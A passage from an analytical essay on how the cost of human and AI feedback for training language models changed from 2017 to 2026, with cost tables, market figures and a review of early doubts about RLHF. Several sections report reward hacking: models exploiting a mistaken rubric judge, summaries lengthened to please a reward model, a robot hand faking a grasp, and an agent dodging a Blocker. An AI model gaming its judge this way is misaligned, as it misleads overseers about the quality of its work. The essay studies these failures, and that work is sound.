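These scores are weakened by the fact that GPT-4o mini judged the answers both during training and in the test, so the trained models might have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. Ten months later, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen. The researchers trained one set of models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, then had three leading models from different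 companies mark the answers again.

Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of this panel on 83% of the items for medical answers and 76% for scientific ones. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items the judge had just begun to credit. In medicine, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of these at the first check and 65% by the end. In science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

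Training reinforces whatever earns credit, including answers the judge credits by mistake. A judge that is right 83% of the time on ordinary answers can therefore be wrong about most of what a model newly learns to do. The judge's usual mistakes were giving full credit to answers that met only part of a requirement, treating unstated points as stated, and accepting a related point in place of the required one.

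When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the panel rejected only 15% to 28% of the newly credited items, with no upward trend. This judge agreed with the panel 92% of the time and made about a seventh as many such mistakes as the first judge, but they were of the same kinds and in almost the same proportions. A better judge therefore reduces the problem, but a second judge from another company may make many of the same kinds of mistakes as the first.

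Even a good judge could not make up for gaps in the scoring guide. Judges using the guides preferred the trained model's answers, but strong judges without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most items in the guides rewarded an answer for including something, so the model included more. The judges without guides were also models, though they agreed with human graders about as often as human graders usually agree with one another.

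Someone therefore has to keep checking the guide as well as the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign for failures of the judge. They measure how much more likely the model's answers become when it can see the guide. While training is working, this gap shrinks, because the model learns to answer as if it could see the guide. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking near the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could have stopped training there without paying for a panel.

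### What 10,000 comparisons cost

Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling one pair of summaries costs 67 cents with a person and 6 cents with a model. They based the human price on Google's labelling service, which charged about 11 cents per 50 words, and on an average length of 304 words for a post with two summaries. Their human price is somewhat higher than the 45 cents estimated from Wu and colleagues' timings.

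The estimate for AI labelling used OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4, although PaLM 2 did the labelling. The prompt averaged 830 tokens (words or pieces of words) at 3 cents per thousand, and the reasoning averaged 61 tokens at 6 cents per thousand. Running each pair in both orders brings the total to 5.7 cents per pair. This seems to leave out a step, since the method runs the model once to produce the reasoning and again to get the choice. If the developer has to pay for the prompt both times, the price is about 11 cents, or a sixth of the human price instead of a tenth.

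AI prices have fallen a long way since. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so they are only a rough guide to how the price of judging a summary has changed. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

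Even at the slowest of Roodman and Bye's rates, the cost would fall from 6 cents to about 0.06 cents in three years. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a 50-step training run in which the judge cost about $12. If each step covered 32 prompts with eight answers each, the judge marked 12,800 answers, checking about seven criteria for each, at about 0.09 cents per answer, which is of the same order of magnitude.

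The table applies these prices to 10,000 comparisons. In the mix, the model labels every comparison and people relabel 7% of them, as in the study by Xu and colleagues.

| Who labels | Human labels | Cost at 2023 prices | Cost if the model's price falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | $6,700 | $6,700 |
| Model | 0 | $600 | $6 |
| Mix | 700 | $1,069 | $475 |

Human judgments account for 44% of the cost of the mix of human and AI judgments at 2023 prices, and 99% after the fall in model prices. Making the model free would save only another $6.

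The $6 in the table also leaves out the cost of checking the model's labels. Comparing them with 500 human comparisons would cost $335 and measure the rate of agreement to within about 4 percentage points. Principles cost little to write, and human labellers need instructions too, but writing a separate guide for every prompt can cost far more. The *Autorubric* run used expert-curated criteria for 321 training prompts. If the expert's time cost $15 per prompt, an invented figure, these criteria would have cost about $4,800, or 400 times as much as the judge.

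### When a model's judgment counts as a human one

A reward model amortises human judgments by spreading their cost over many outputs. It is less clear that a model applying written principles does the same, because it might be applying preferences of its own. Liu and colleagues treat the AI label as a stand-in for the probability that a person would prefer one output to another. They ask how closely the label matches that probability and how any bias affects later training.

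It is therefore reasonable to count a model's judgment as an amortised human judgment if people set the standard it applies, and if a fresh sample of human judgments shows that it applies the standard about as well as another person would. The standard can be a set of principles, a guide, an answer key or a few thousand ratings. The human judgments have to be about outputs from the model being trained, and developers have to repeat the check as training goes on, because agreement on ordinary outputs is weak evidence of agreement on the outputs that training will produce. They also need to check which way the judge errs, because the trained model will pick up any consistent preference, such as one for long answers.

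For judgments that pass, the human cost of each one is

c = (H × w) / (N × r)

where H is the hours people spend writing the standard and checking the judge, w is their wage, N is the number of judgments the model makes and r is their reliability, measured against people. Suppose the principles take 20 hours to write and people check 500 comparisons at two minutes each. At $15 an hour this costs $550. Spread over the 182,831 comparisons in *Constitutional AI*, with r at an assumed 0.5, it comes to 0.6 cents per judgment. A human comparison at 45 cents with a reliability of 0.45 costs $1 on the same basis. The formula leaves out computing, and also any human feedback that went into the judge itself, which a laboratory that trained its own judge would have to count.

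By this rule, the AI labels for summaries and helpful replies in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* count, mainly because human raters could not tell the resulting models apart in quality. The harmlessness labels in *Constitutional AI* probably count too, since people preferred the results to those from human labels, though the human labels were out of date. A program's verdict counts when people wrote the answer key and want only the right answer. GPT-4o mini's marks in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues do not count, because by the end of training the panel rejected most of what the model had newly credited. The judge in *ALMA* applied a standard people had set, but nobody checked its 100 million scores against people's own, so its case remains undecided.

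## How much did the cost fall overall, and why did spending still rise?

Between 2017 and 2026, the price of a label rose. The cost per useful judgment also rose when the method moved from games to text, then fell steeply for text that a model can judge well. Judging professional work, such as legal briefs, remains expensive. Laboratories' spending on human data grew to billions of dollars a year.

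### The costs from 2017 to 2026

The table below lists the main projects described so far. A dash marks a figure that is unpublished or does not apply, and "est." marks an estimate. Where the wage is unknown, totals use $15 an hour.

The last row covers the writing of scoring guides for training models, a kind of work that professionals do, rather than one project. They often spend 10 hours or more on a guide, according to *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge. The wage is the average at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. It is weak evidence because it comes from the magazine Big Think secondhand, through a recruiter's guide, *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025). The number of answers per guide is based on Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, which assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times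 in a training run and a laboratory uses the task in five runs.

| Project | Time per label | Hourly wage | Agreement | Outputs scored per label | Total human cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games, 2017 (Christiano and colleagues) | 3–5 seconds | $7.25 (est.) | – | 364 (est.) | $36 per game (est.) | Beat the true reward in Enduro, failed at Qbert |
| Styled text, 2019 (Ziegler and colleagues) | – | – | 38%, choosing from four | 400 | – | Preferred to the untuned model's text 86% of the time |
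| Reddit summaries, 2020 (Stiennon and colleagues) | 2 minutes (est.) | – | 77%, with researchers | 15 | $30,000 (est.) | Preferred to Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time |
| Summaries of novels, 2021 (Wu and colleagues) | 1.8 minutes | – | – | – | $21,000 for 20,000 examples (est.) | Beat a model trained on written summaries alone |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (Ouyang and colleagues) | – | – | 73% | – | – | Preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time |
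| Reddit summaries with AI labels, 2023 (Lee and colleagues) | – | – | 78%, model with people | – | – | As good as with human labels |
| ALMA, 2024 (Yasunaga and colleagues) | – | – | – | 25,000 | – | Scored 8.22, against 8.25 for Meta's own model |
| Car racing, 2026 (Kazantzidis and colleagues) | 7.1 seconds | – | – | – | $15 (est.) | Best model from plain comparisons, using 500 |
| Professional scoring guides, 2025–26 | 10 hours | $95 (est.) | – | 320 (est.) | $950 per guide (est.) | – |

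Wages are the largest gap in the data. Llama 2 is missing because Meta has not published how long its more than one million comparisons took or what they cost. At the 45 to 67 cents per comparison estimated for summaries, they would have cost at least $450,000 to $670,000.

### Which conclusions survive the uncertainty?

Five rows have enough information to calculate a range of costs per useful judgment with the formula (t × w) / (A × r). The first four use wages from $5 to $30 an hour. *Feeding the machine* reports that Surge AI, a large supplier of human ratings, paid its workers roughly the upper figure, and the lower one allows for labellers in poorer countries. For scoring guides, the wage range is $30 to $150 an hour. Each cost range runs from the lowest-cost combination of assumptions to the highest.

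| Work | Time per label (t) | Outputs per label (A) | Reliability (r) | Low (est.) | High (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari clips, 2017 | 3–5 seconds | 364 | 0.5–1 | 0.001 cents | 0.02 cents |
| Styled text, 2019 | 0.5–2 minutes (assumed) | 400 | 0.17 | 0.06 cents | 1.4 cents |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 1.9–4.6 minutes (est.) | 15 | 0.38–0.54 | 1.9 cents | 40 cents |
| ALMA's chat answers, 2024 | 1–5 minutes (assumed) | 25,000 | 0.0064–0.55 | 0.0006 cents | 1.6 cents |
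| Scoring guides, 2025–26 | 1–10 hours (est.) | 64–320 (est.) | 0.44–0.71 | 13 cents | $53 |

The reliability figures in the last two rows are (2p − 1)², where p is the judging model's accuracy. ALMA's judge picked the better answer 87% of the time on a standard test, which gives 0.55, but only 54% of the time on the hardest chat questions, which gives 0.0064. The range for scoring guides comes from the two judges that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, which agreed with a panel of stronger models 83% and 92% of the time.

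The cost rose between 2017 and 2020 under any choice of assumptions. Even the lowest estimate for a Reddit summary is about 80 times the highest for an Atari clip. The cost then fell between 2020 and 2024, again under any choice of assumptions, though the lowest estimate for 2020 is only just above the highest for 2024. Those two estimates assume that the Reddit labellers earned $5 an hour, ALMA's raters earned $30, and ALMA's judge was little more accurate than chance. If both groups earned the same wage, the cost fell at least sevenfold. Most of the fall came from scoring about 1,600 times as many outputs for each human label.

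The cost ranges for Atari and ALMA overlap, so it is unclear from these figures whether a useful judgment cost less in 2024 than in 2017. The ranges for Reddit summaries and scoring guides also overlap, so that comparison is inconclusive too. If marking a whole answer counts as one judgment, scoring guides cost more than ALMA's judgments on any of these assumptions. But a guide with 12 criteria produces 12 marks per answer, and each mark costs between 1 cent and $4.40, which overlaps with ALMA's range.

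Labels became more expensive because people spent longer on each one and earned more. The cost per useful judgment changed differently because the number of outputs scored per label fell between 2017 and 2020 and then rose enormously.

Cost per result can be compared only where the task stayed the same, and the record has few such cases. The clearest is Reddit summaries in 2023, where people equally liked the summaries produced using human and AI labels, and the AI labels cost between a sixth and a tenth as much. The simulated backflip took 900 comparisons in 2017 and 50 in 2021, which would be a drop from about $6.50 to 36 cents at the 2017 labeling speed and wage. But the 61% for summaries in 2020 and the 85% for InstructGPT in 2022 measure success against different baselines on different tasks, so dividing dollars by those percentages would produce a meaningless trend.

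### The judgments of 2026 are different goods

To measure how much the cost fell, we have to compare what the same feedback cost in different years. In 2017, researchers bought a few thousand human choices between two-second video clips. They can still buy such choices, and the car-racing comparisons of 2026 suggest that these have not become cheaper. But large laboratories now spend their money mainly on other things, including lawyers' scoring guides, which would have been useless in 2017 because no model could have learned from them.

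The average price of a judgment can rise even when no individual price changes, because the mix of judgments can change. Suppose a laboratory buys 1,000 easy judgments at 50 cents each and 10 hard ones at $100 each, spending $1,500 in total, or about $1.49 per judgment. The next year, a model makes the easy judgments for almost nothing, and the laboratory buys only the 10 hard ones. The average price of a human judgment is now $100, about 67 times as high, but total spending has fallen by a third. Anyone who tracked only the average price would conclude that human feedback had become much more expensive.

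The same work can also become less productive as models improve. In 2025, The Information interviewed a linguistics expert who wrote tasks that OpenAI's models could not yet do. He found three or four a week with the o3 model, but only one or two with its successor, GPT-5. If his hours and pay stayed the same, each successful task cost about 2.3 times as much. This is one person's experience, but it is a rare case in which only the model changed while the worker and the job stayed the same.

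### What experts earn and what laboratories spend

The highest advertised rates are far above normal pay. Recruiters offered attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertisements from many platforms. In early December, it gave a median of $90 an hour for mathematics and science jobs open to people in the United States. For law, medicine and finance, the median ranged from $24 to $300 an hour depending on the platform.

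Contractors do not necessarily earn the advertised rates, however. At Labelbox, a supplier to OpenAI, about 20% of contractors earned more than $90 an hour in 2025, according to ForkLog's *Office AI*, which summarises reporting by The Information. The work is also insecure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes specialists on $150 an hour or more whom the platforms treat as expendable. Workers have sued Surge AI and Scale AI in California over unpaid wages.

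Mercor's accounts show more clearly what laboratories buy. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a Chinese account of the same reporting by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. In that account, June's revenue ran at an annual rate of $2 billion, which implies about $3.7 million a day in contractor pay. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, gives a similar figure, more than $4 million a day.

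Other suppliers have grown even faster. Handshake began as a job site for students and entered the business in early 2025. Within about a year, its annualized revenue from AI training rose from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion, The Information reported. Investors seem to expect more growth. In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

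Estimates of the laboratories' total spending are much rougher. Investors and industry insiders told The Verge that it exceeded $10 billion in 2025, mostly from about five companies. Figures for individual laboratories imply a lower total. OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion that year on experts and on reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces and applications where models practise tasks. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments the following year, according to a report by The Information cited by Barber and Denain in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Lu cites a Time magazine estimate of roughly $1 billion a year for each leading laboratory. At that rate, five laboratories would spend about $5 billion, around half the insiders' total. The estimates may also count different things, since an environment contains software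 as well as human judgment.

Scoring guides alone could account for a large part of such budgets. People in the industry told The Verge that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for a single training run. If each takes 10 hours at $95 an hour, 10,000 guides cost $9.5 million and 100,000 cost $95 million, not including the supplier's share.

### Does human data cost more than computing?

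In 2017, one Atari run cost $36 for human feedback and $25 for computing. Zhu and Kang attempted the same comparison for the whole industry in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They added up the 2024 revenues of the main labelling companies and compared the total with the computing cost of training that year's leading models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The labelling revenues were about 3.1 times the computing cost.

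The revenues and computing costs in that comparison cover different things. The revenues include income from customers who trained none of those models, and from data for experiments that failed. The computing costs include only the final training run of each model, leaving out earlier experiments and data centre construction. Zhu and Kang acknowledge the limits of the computing figures.

They also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They say the 88-fold figure is largely due to Mercor's growth from a tiny base. It cannot describe the industry's total revenue. Surge AI and Scale AI together took in nearly $1.9 billion in 2024, so 88-fold growth would mean the entire industry earned only about $21 million in 2023, yet Scale AI alone was valued at nearly $14 billion by early 2024.

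Zhu and Kang's two case studies depend on assumed prices. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, needed about $500,000 of computing for its reinforcement learning and used about 140,000 training items. At $100 an item, human data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. But Zhu and Kang chose the $100 figure, and it assumes that people produced the items, which may not be how MiniMax got them. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying people to write all the text that 64 models learned from would cost at least 10 times as much as training the models. Developers almost never pay that cost, so the estimate is not a guide to their budgets.

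Human data can cost more than the final training run and still be a modest part of what a laboratory spends. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing to develop its models in 2025, about four times the sum it had discussed spending on environments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company's bill for computing and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, reached that amount in the first half of 2026. A billion dollars a year for environments would be about 6% of spending at that rate.

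### Did cheaper judgments create their own demand?

Spending may have risen because cheaper judgments led laboratories to buy many more of them. This raises total spending only if the quantity grows by a larger factor than the cost falls. For example, if a useful judgment costs a tenth as much as before and a laboratory uses 20 times as many, it spends twice as much.

Nobody publishes the number of judgments that laboratories use, so a direct test is impossible, but Mercor's payroll suggests that people are doing more work. In autumn 2025 the company paid over $1.5 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors, according to *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*. By August 2026 it was paying more than $4 million a day, and the reported number of contractors was still 30,000. If hours had stayed the same, average pay would have had to rise from $95 an hour to about $250,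 far above most advertised rates, so contractors probably worked many more hours.

But cheaper judgments may not be why spending rose. Laboratories were also spending much more on computing, and spending on human feedback may rise with it. Mechanize estimates that a model's attempts at one reinforcement-learning task use $480 of computing per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. A badly designed task wastes that money. If two more hours of an expert's time, costing $190, reduce the chance of a useless task by 10 percentage points, they save $240 of computing on average. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it benefits if laboratories believe this, but the reasoning holds as long as its estimate of computing costs is roughly right.

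The growth rates fit this account. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 ran at 3.4 times its 2025 rate. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The match may be partly coincidence, because Mercor is only one supplier and was gaining customers from its rivals. Still, larger training budgets alone could explain the extra hours, even if the cost of judgment had not fallen.

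### Experts took over from the crowd

A move from crowd workers to specialists should raise average pay and favour companies that recruit professionals, and both have happened. Mercor's reported average of $95 an hour is about three times what Surge AI paid its general workforce. The market value of Appen, an Australian company built on crowd labour, fell from $4.3 billion in 2020 to under $130 million in 2025. The move to specialists may not fully explain Appen's decline, because 80% of its revenue came from five customers and losing even one could do great damage.

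The price of a judgment rose mainly because each one takes longer, and higher wages explain little of the increase. An Atari comparison cost 0.7 cents in pay, while a scoring guide costs about $950, or 131,000 times as much. The hourly wage rose 13-fold, from $7.25 to $95, while the time required rose 10,000-fold, from 3.6 seconds to 10 hours. Even if laboratories could hire lawyers at the American minimum wage, a guide would still cost $72.50.

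### Models took over the easy work

If models are replacing people on easy judgments, laboratories should be buying fewer simple labels and using people for work that models cannot yet do. They already had a financial reason to do so in 2022, when *Unnatural Instructions* put the cost of a training example at 1 or 2 cents if a model wrote it and at least 50 cents if a person did. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons and use AI feedback. Apart from comparisons, he says, human work now goes mainly into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do.

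The largest laboratories, however, still buy the simpler kinds of data. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, told The Verge that demand for them keeps growing and that new forms of training add to it. Chen sells this data, but the laboratories have good reason to keep buying some of it because they need fresh human judgments to check their automatic judges.

Replacement on its own would also have reduced spending, as in the example of the 1,000 easy judgments. It helps explain why the remaining human work is harder and slower, and the move to specialists explains why that work pays better. Total spending could rise only if laboratories wanted much more of this work, and the extra hours at Mercor suggest that they do.

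In 2025, OpenAI planned to increase its yearly spending on experts and environments from about $1 billion to $8 billion by 2030, or about 52% a year. However, Daniel Kang, one of the two researchers who compared data with computing, told The Verge that the need for human data should shrink as models improve, if the laboratories are right about where AI is heading.

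## Which early verdicts failed, which held, and what went wrong in the failed ones?

The broadest doubt about human feedback, that it would take too much human time to be practical, was wrong, but several narrower claims were right. Two of them have become more important as models have improved: people misjudge difficult work, and models learn to exploit whatever judges them.

None of the doubters wrote down what would have changed their minds, so the tests in this table are reconstructions. The tests also favour the method, because one practical success is enough to refute the claim that it is impractical, which no number of failures could prove.

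| Claim | What would have refuted it | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having people reward every step costs too much | An affordable run in which they did | Developers trained reward models instead | Right |
| Training on human evaluations is impractical because it needs too many labels | A useful system trained on an affordable number | Atari agents learned from about five hours of labelling, and InstructGPT from 33,207 rankings | Wrong |
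| Labels for one system do not fit the next | Old labels that train new systems well | Old Reddit labels stayed useful, but developers kept buying new ones | Partly right |
| Watching every action until a Blocker takes over will not scale | The same scheme, unchanged, working in a complex game after a few days of watching | The estimate of at least a year for one game still follows from the scheme's assumptions | Right |
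| Rare catastrophes make human oversight impractical in general | An affordable method that prevents them all in a complex setting | The claim covers every future method, so failures so far cannot confirm it | Untestable |
| People's labels are too unreliable to train on | A good model trained on labels with ordinary disagreement | Labels with 73% agreement worked, and eBay's star ratings did not | Partly right |
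| People cannot judge work they do not fully understand | People reliably finding the mistakes in hard work | Evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in one model's summaries | Right |
| Models learn to pass cheap checks without doing what people want | Outputs that keep improving however hard a model trains against its judge | Summaries improved, then got worse | Right |

The opinion was wrong in the form Christiano recalled, which had no date and was not limited to particular tasks. A narrower claim in 2017, that the method would not yet work for language, would have been right for about two years. Christiano's own prototype with that year's language models was not promising enough to scale up.

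### One implementation and the whole approach

Saunders and colleagues wrote that their own implementation would not scale. Their estimates applied only to the scheme they had built. Because those estimates ran to months or years of watching, their conclusion is easy to misremember as a verdict on human oversight in general.

Their experiments also give evidence against the claim that labels are useful only for the system they were collected on. After a person had overseen one Pong agent for about four hours, Saunders and colleagues used the resulting Blocker on several other agents. Some had a different design, one used a different learning algorithm, and one had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe for all of these agents without any new labels.

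Pong's rule was very simple, though, and the Blocker did worse in Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird. The researchers counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. Agents in this game tend to learn that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, which earns more points than moving on to the second. An early Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it, and the Blocker did not recognise the danger. Deaths rose almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight.

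The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then trained it again. Deaths fell 20-fold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, but the aim was none at all. Human time was clearly not the obstacle here. The researchers looked for the mistakes only after the agent had exploited the Blocker's weakness.

### What the failed claim got wrong

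The doubters were right about the numerator in the formula for the cost per useful judgment, c = (t × w) / (A × r). Human evaluation is slow, and people have to be paid for it. If anything, the doubters underestimated the numerator. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a good evaluation might take several hours, and professionals now often spend 10 hours or more on one scoring guide.

If the doubters pictured a person scoring everything the system did, their mistake was in A, the number of outputs scored for each label, which is 1 when everything is scored by hand. Christiano and colleagues raised A to about 364 in Atari by training a reward model, which they said reduced the cost of human oversight enough for it to be "practically applied to state-of-the-art RL systems". At the minimum wage, watching all 926 hours of an agent's play would have cost about $6,700, compared with $36 for the labels.

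Another mistake was to treat the learning algorithm as fixed. The human cost of a training run is the number of labels it needs multiplied by the time per label and the labeler's wage, and better algorithms reduced the number of labels. The simulated backflip needed 900 comparisons in 2017 and 50 in 2021. Because the factors multiply, if a task needs a tenth as many labels and each takes a tenth as long, the cost falls 100-fold.

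A better algorithm can lower A, because A is the number of outputs scored divided by n. If a new algorithm needs the same number of labels but learns from a tenth as many outputs, A falls tenfold and the cost per useful judgment rises tenfold, but the human cost of the run stays the same. For this mistake, the total cost is a better guide than c.

Hardly anyone in 2016 could have counted on pretrained language models, which further reduced the number of labels needed by a large factor. In experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, doubling the size of the reward model improved its accuracy about as much as tripling the number of labels. Their smallest reward model had 160 million parameters, and the larger of the two they used to train summarisers had 6.7 billion, about 5.4 doublings. To make up that difference with labels alone, the small model would need roughly 450 times as many, or 29 million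 comparisons instead of 64,832. At two minutes each, that is nearly a million hours of work. This calculation extrapolates the trend for labels far beyond the range the researchers measured, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain. But it suggests why a careful estimate made before these models existed could be far too high.

The doubters may also have left out what the result would be worth, which the formula omits because it measures only cost. In 2017 the question hardly arose, since an Atari game already supplies a score and nobody needed to buy a substitute. Five years later, people preferred the outputs of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. A developer can spend a lot on labels if the alternative is to build and run a model that size. Whether labels are too expensive depends on their purpose, which changed from a research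 demonstration to a commercial product.

These diagnoses are inferences. Christiano did not record the doubters' calculations, if they made any, so there is no way to tell how many of them made each mistake.

### Did developers need RLHF?

Christiano himself argued in 2023 that RLHF was not very important commercially. He thought that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious remaining faults. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought others would have developed it by then anyway.

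Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT alone had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. The chatbot had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

Christiano replied that much else had changed. The underlying model had improved considerably since GPT-3, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold conversations with ordinary users and made it easy to try, and most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which learned by imitation, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference between them. He thought a ChatGPT trained only on good dialogues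 would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka doubted that anyone could easily write such dialogues. Earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said controversial things, and he thought training a model to imitate examples gave developers less control over this than human feedback did. Christiano agreed that imitation was worse, but he did not agree that the difference explained ChatGPT's success.

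Another participant suggested that both could be partly right if imitation produces good answers almost as often as RLHF but is worse at preventing bad ones. Tests of average quality would then show a small difference, even though a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about its worst answers.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. Habryka took it as an example of what happens without RLHF, relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier imitation-trained models did not. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find. With so many differences, it is weak evidence about RLHF in particular.

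Controlled experiments are more informative, and they give each side some support. Stiennon and colleagues compared two summarisation models of the same size. Labellers gave the top score to 45% of summaries from the model trained on human feedback and to 20% from the model trained only to imitate Reddit users' summaries. In a related test, differences in summary length explained about a third of the gap between the two methods. The Reddit users' own summaries got the top score 23% of the time, so the imitation model nearly matched its examples, while the feedback model far exceeded them. Better examples would presumably have produced a better imitation model. In a later project on summarising books, the same people wrote summaries and compared them. Collecting more comparisons produced a better model than writing more summaries did, and took 36% less human time.

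The best later evidence for Christiano's view comes from ALMA in 2024. Learning from example answers accounted for 93% of the improvement in that model's score, and ten rounds of training with an AI judge accounted for the other 7%. However, GPT-4o assigned the scores, and a small gain near the top of such a scale may be harder to achieve than a large one near the bottom.

None of these experiments can show what would have happened to ChatGPT without RLHF. Christiano and Habryka also both had a stake in the answer. Habryka was one of the people who said Christiano's work had sped up dangerous AI, and Christiano was defending himself against that charge, which is weaker if RLHF made little commercial difference.

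If Christiano is right, the early experiments showed that human feedback was practical but not that developers needed it. The doubters would still be wrong, because they had called it impractical. But the labels would add only the difference in value between a model trained on feedback and the best model that imitation could produce. That would be much less than the value of ChatGPT.

The alternative would also have needed human judgment, because somebody has to write or choose the good dialogues. But the reward model and the reinforcement learning might have been unnecessary, and many developers have since dropped both by training directly on comparisons. Christiano also said that he and his colleagues had discussed early on the possibility that models might one day predict people's judgments well enough to make new labels unnecessary. This has partly happened with AI feedback.

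### People misjudge hard tasks

By 2023 RLHF had become the main way to prepare language models for release, and researchers were asking what it could not do. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) listed 23 problems. They called 13 tractable, meaning that better methods could address them within RLHF, and 10 fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. They described the distinction as soft, and it rests more on their judgment than on measurement.

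Their list sorts the old doubts about human labellers much as the table above does. They class careless mistakes as tractable, but people's inability to evaluate difficult work and the ease with which a model can mislead them as fundamental. They also class cost as fundamental, but they treat it as a trade-off between the price and quality of feedback, no longer as a reason to avoid the method.

In 2022, William Saunders, who had led the Pong experiments, worked with other colleagues to test human evaluators. Casper and colleagues report that people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In other research that year, people failed to notice security flaws that AI assistants had introduced into their code. Christiano had warned in 2016 about systems that understand the world better than their evaluators, but these evaluators were already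 missing serious errors in the work of far weaker systems.

Sometimes evaluators cannot see what they need to judge. In one experiment, people judged flat images of a simulated robot hand as it learned to grasp an object. The system learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, which looked the same to them as grasping it.

Errors like these make labeling very expensive even when each label is cheap. If people choose the better of two outputs only 55% of the time, the reliability r is (2 × 0.55 − 1)², or 0.01, so it takes 100 times as many labels as with perfect judges, and at 50% no number of labels is enough.

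Buying more labels can even make a reward model more confident in a mistake. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of action, A and B. People always recognise that A is worth 1. B is worth 10, but they recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it at 0. Asked to compare the two, they choose A 60% of the time, so a reward model trained on their comparisons will score A higher. Yet their own ratings of B average 4, four times the value of A. More comparisons would measure the 60% more precisely without correcting the ranking.

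Developers have responded by giving evaluators help from AI, as Christiano proposed, or by using tasks whose answers a program can check. Neither method relies on unaided human judgment, so they don't disprove his claim that such judgment would fail.

### Training against an imperfect judge

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that hides a mess under the rug because its reward depends on a quick look. Stiennon and colleagues later saw the equivalent in a text summariser. They used a penalty to keep the summariser close to its starting point. When they weakened the penalty beyond a certain level, the reward model's scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less.

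They used an early reward model for this test, and later ones may have withstood more training. But even their best reward model had exploitable biases. The researchers had labellers make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether the reward model preferred the improved version. Overall it did so 83% of the time, almost as often as other people did (84%). When the edit made the summary shorter, the figure fell to 63%, compared with 76% for people. A summariser trained against this reward model can therefore score higher by writing longer summaries than people want.

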